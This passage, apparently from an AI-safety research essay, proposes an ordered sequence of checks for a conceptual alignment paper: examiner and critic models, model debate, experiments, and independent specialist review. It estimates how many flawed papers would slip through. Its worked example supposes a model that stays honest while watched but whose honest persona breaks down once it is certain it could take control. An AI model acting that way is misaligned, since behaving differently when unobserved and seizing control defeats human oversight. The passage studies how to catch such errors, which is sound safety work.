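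The finding is a reason to fund several human groups that start from different assumptions, and to have each group reach its verdict before seeing the others'. At least one group should reject the theory that most of the papers rely on, because people who reject it are the most likely to ask what would follow if it were false.

### An order for one conceptual paper

Suppose an agent submits a paper arguing that a model that is honest when people can check its answers will also be honest when they can't, because training has given it an honest persona. Forecasts might help decide whether to examine the paper soon. A cautious developer could then apply the other methods in roughly this order, starting with the checks that take the least effort.

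| Step | What it could catch |
|---|---|
| Examiner models question the author model and compare the paper with its notes and sources | Contradictions, invented sources and unsupported steps |
| People and several dissimilar models write objections, and a tested judge rates each one | Fallacies, and omissions that at least one critic thinks of |
| Two models debate the strongest objection | Replies that sound good but collapse under challenge |
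| Researchers test a prediction on which the paper and a rival view differ | False claims about behaviour that they can safely observe |
| Specialists with different assumptions review the paper separately, then answer one another's objections | Errors that take expertise to see, and assumptions that only one school accepts |
| The people responsible for the overall safety assessment link the paper to its assumptions | Double counting of evidence |

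The specialists should record a first verdict before they see the models' verdicts, to limit the confirmation bias that Recchia and colleagues found. The order is only a proposal, and nobody has measured how much wrong work would pass the whole sequence.

A wrong paper would pass every step if the models and specialists all shared its mistake and no safe experiment could expose it. In this example, everyone might accept that training produces a stable persona, even though the persona would break down once the model was certain it could take control. The examiners would find no contradiction, the critics wouldn't think of the decisive objection, and the experiments would all support the paper.

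Such papers could make up most of the errors that remain. Suppose each of the first five steps misses half of all wrong papers. If their misses were independent, only about 3 per cent of wrong papers would pass all five. If instead a fifth of wrong papers contain a mistake that no step can catch, and misses are independent for the rest, about 21 per cent would pass, even though each step still misses half overall.

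The last step can't expose such a mistake, but it limits the damage if someone discovers it later. Because the record links each paper to its assumptions, the developer could find every verdict that relied on the false assumption and recalculate the assessment.
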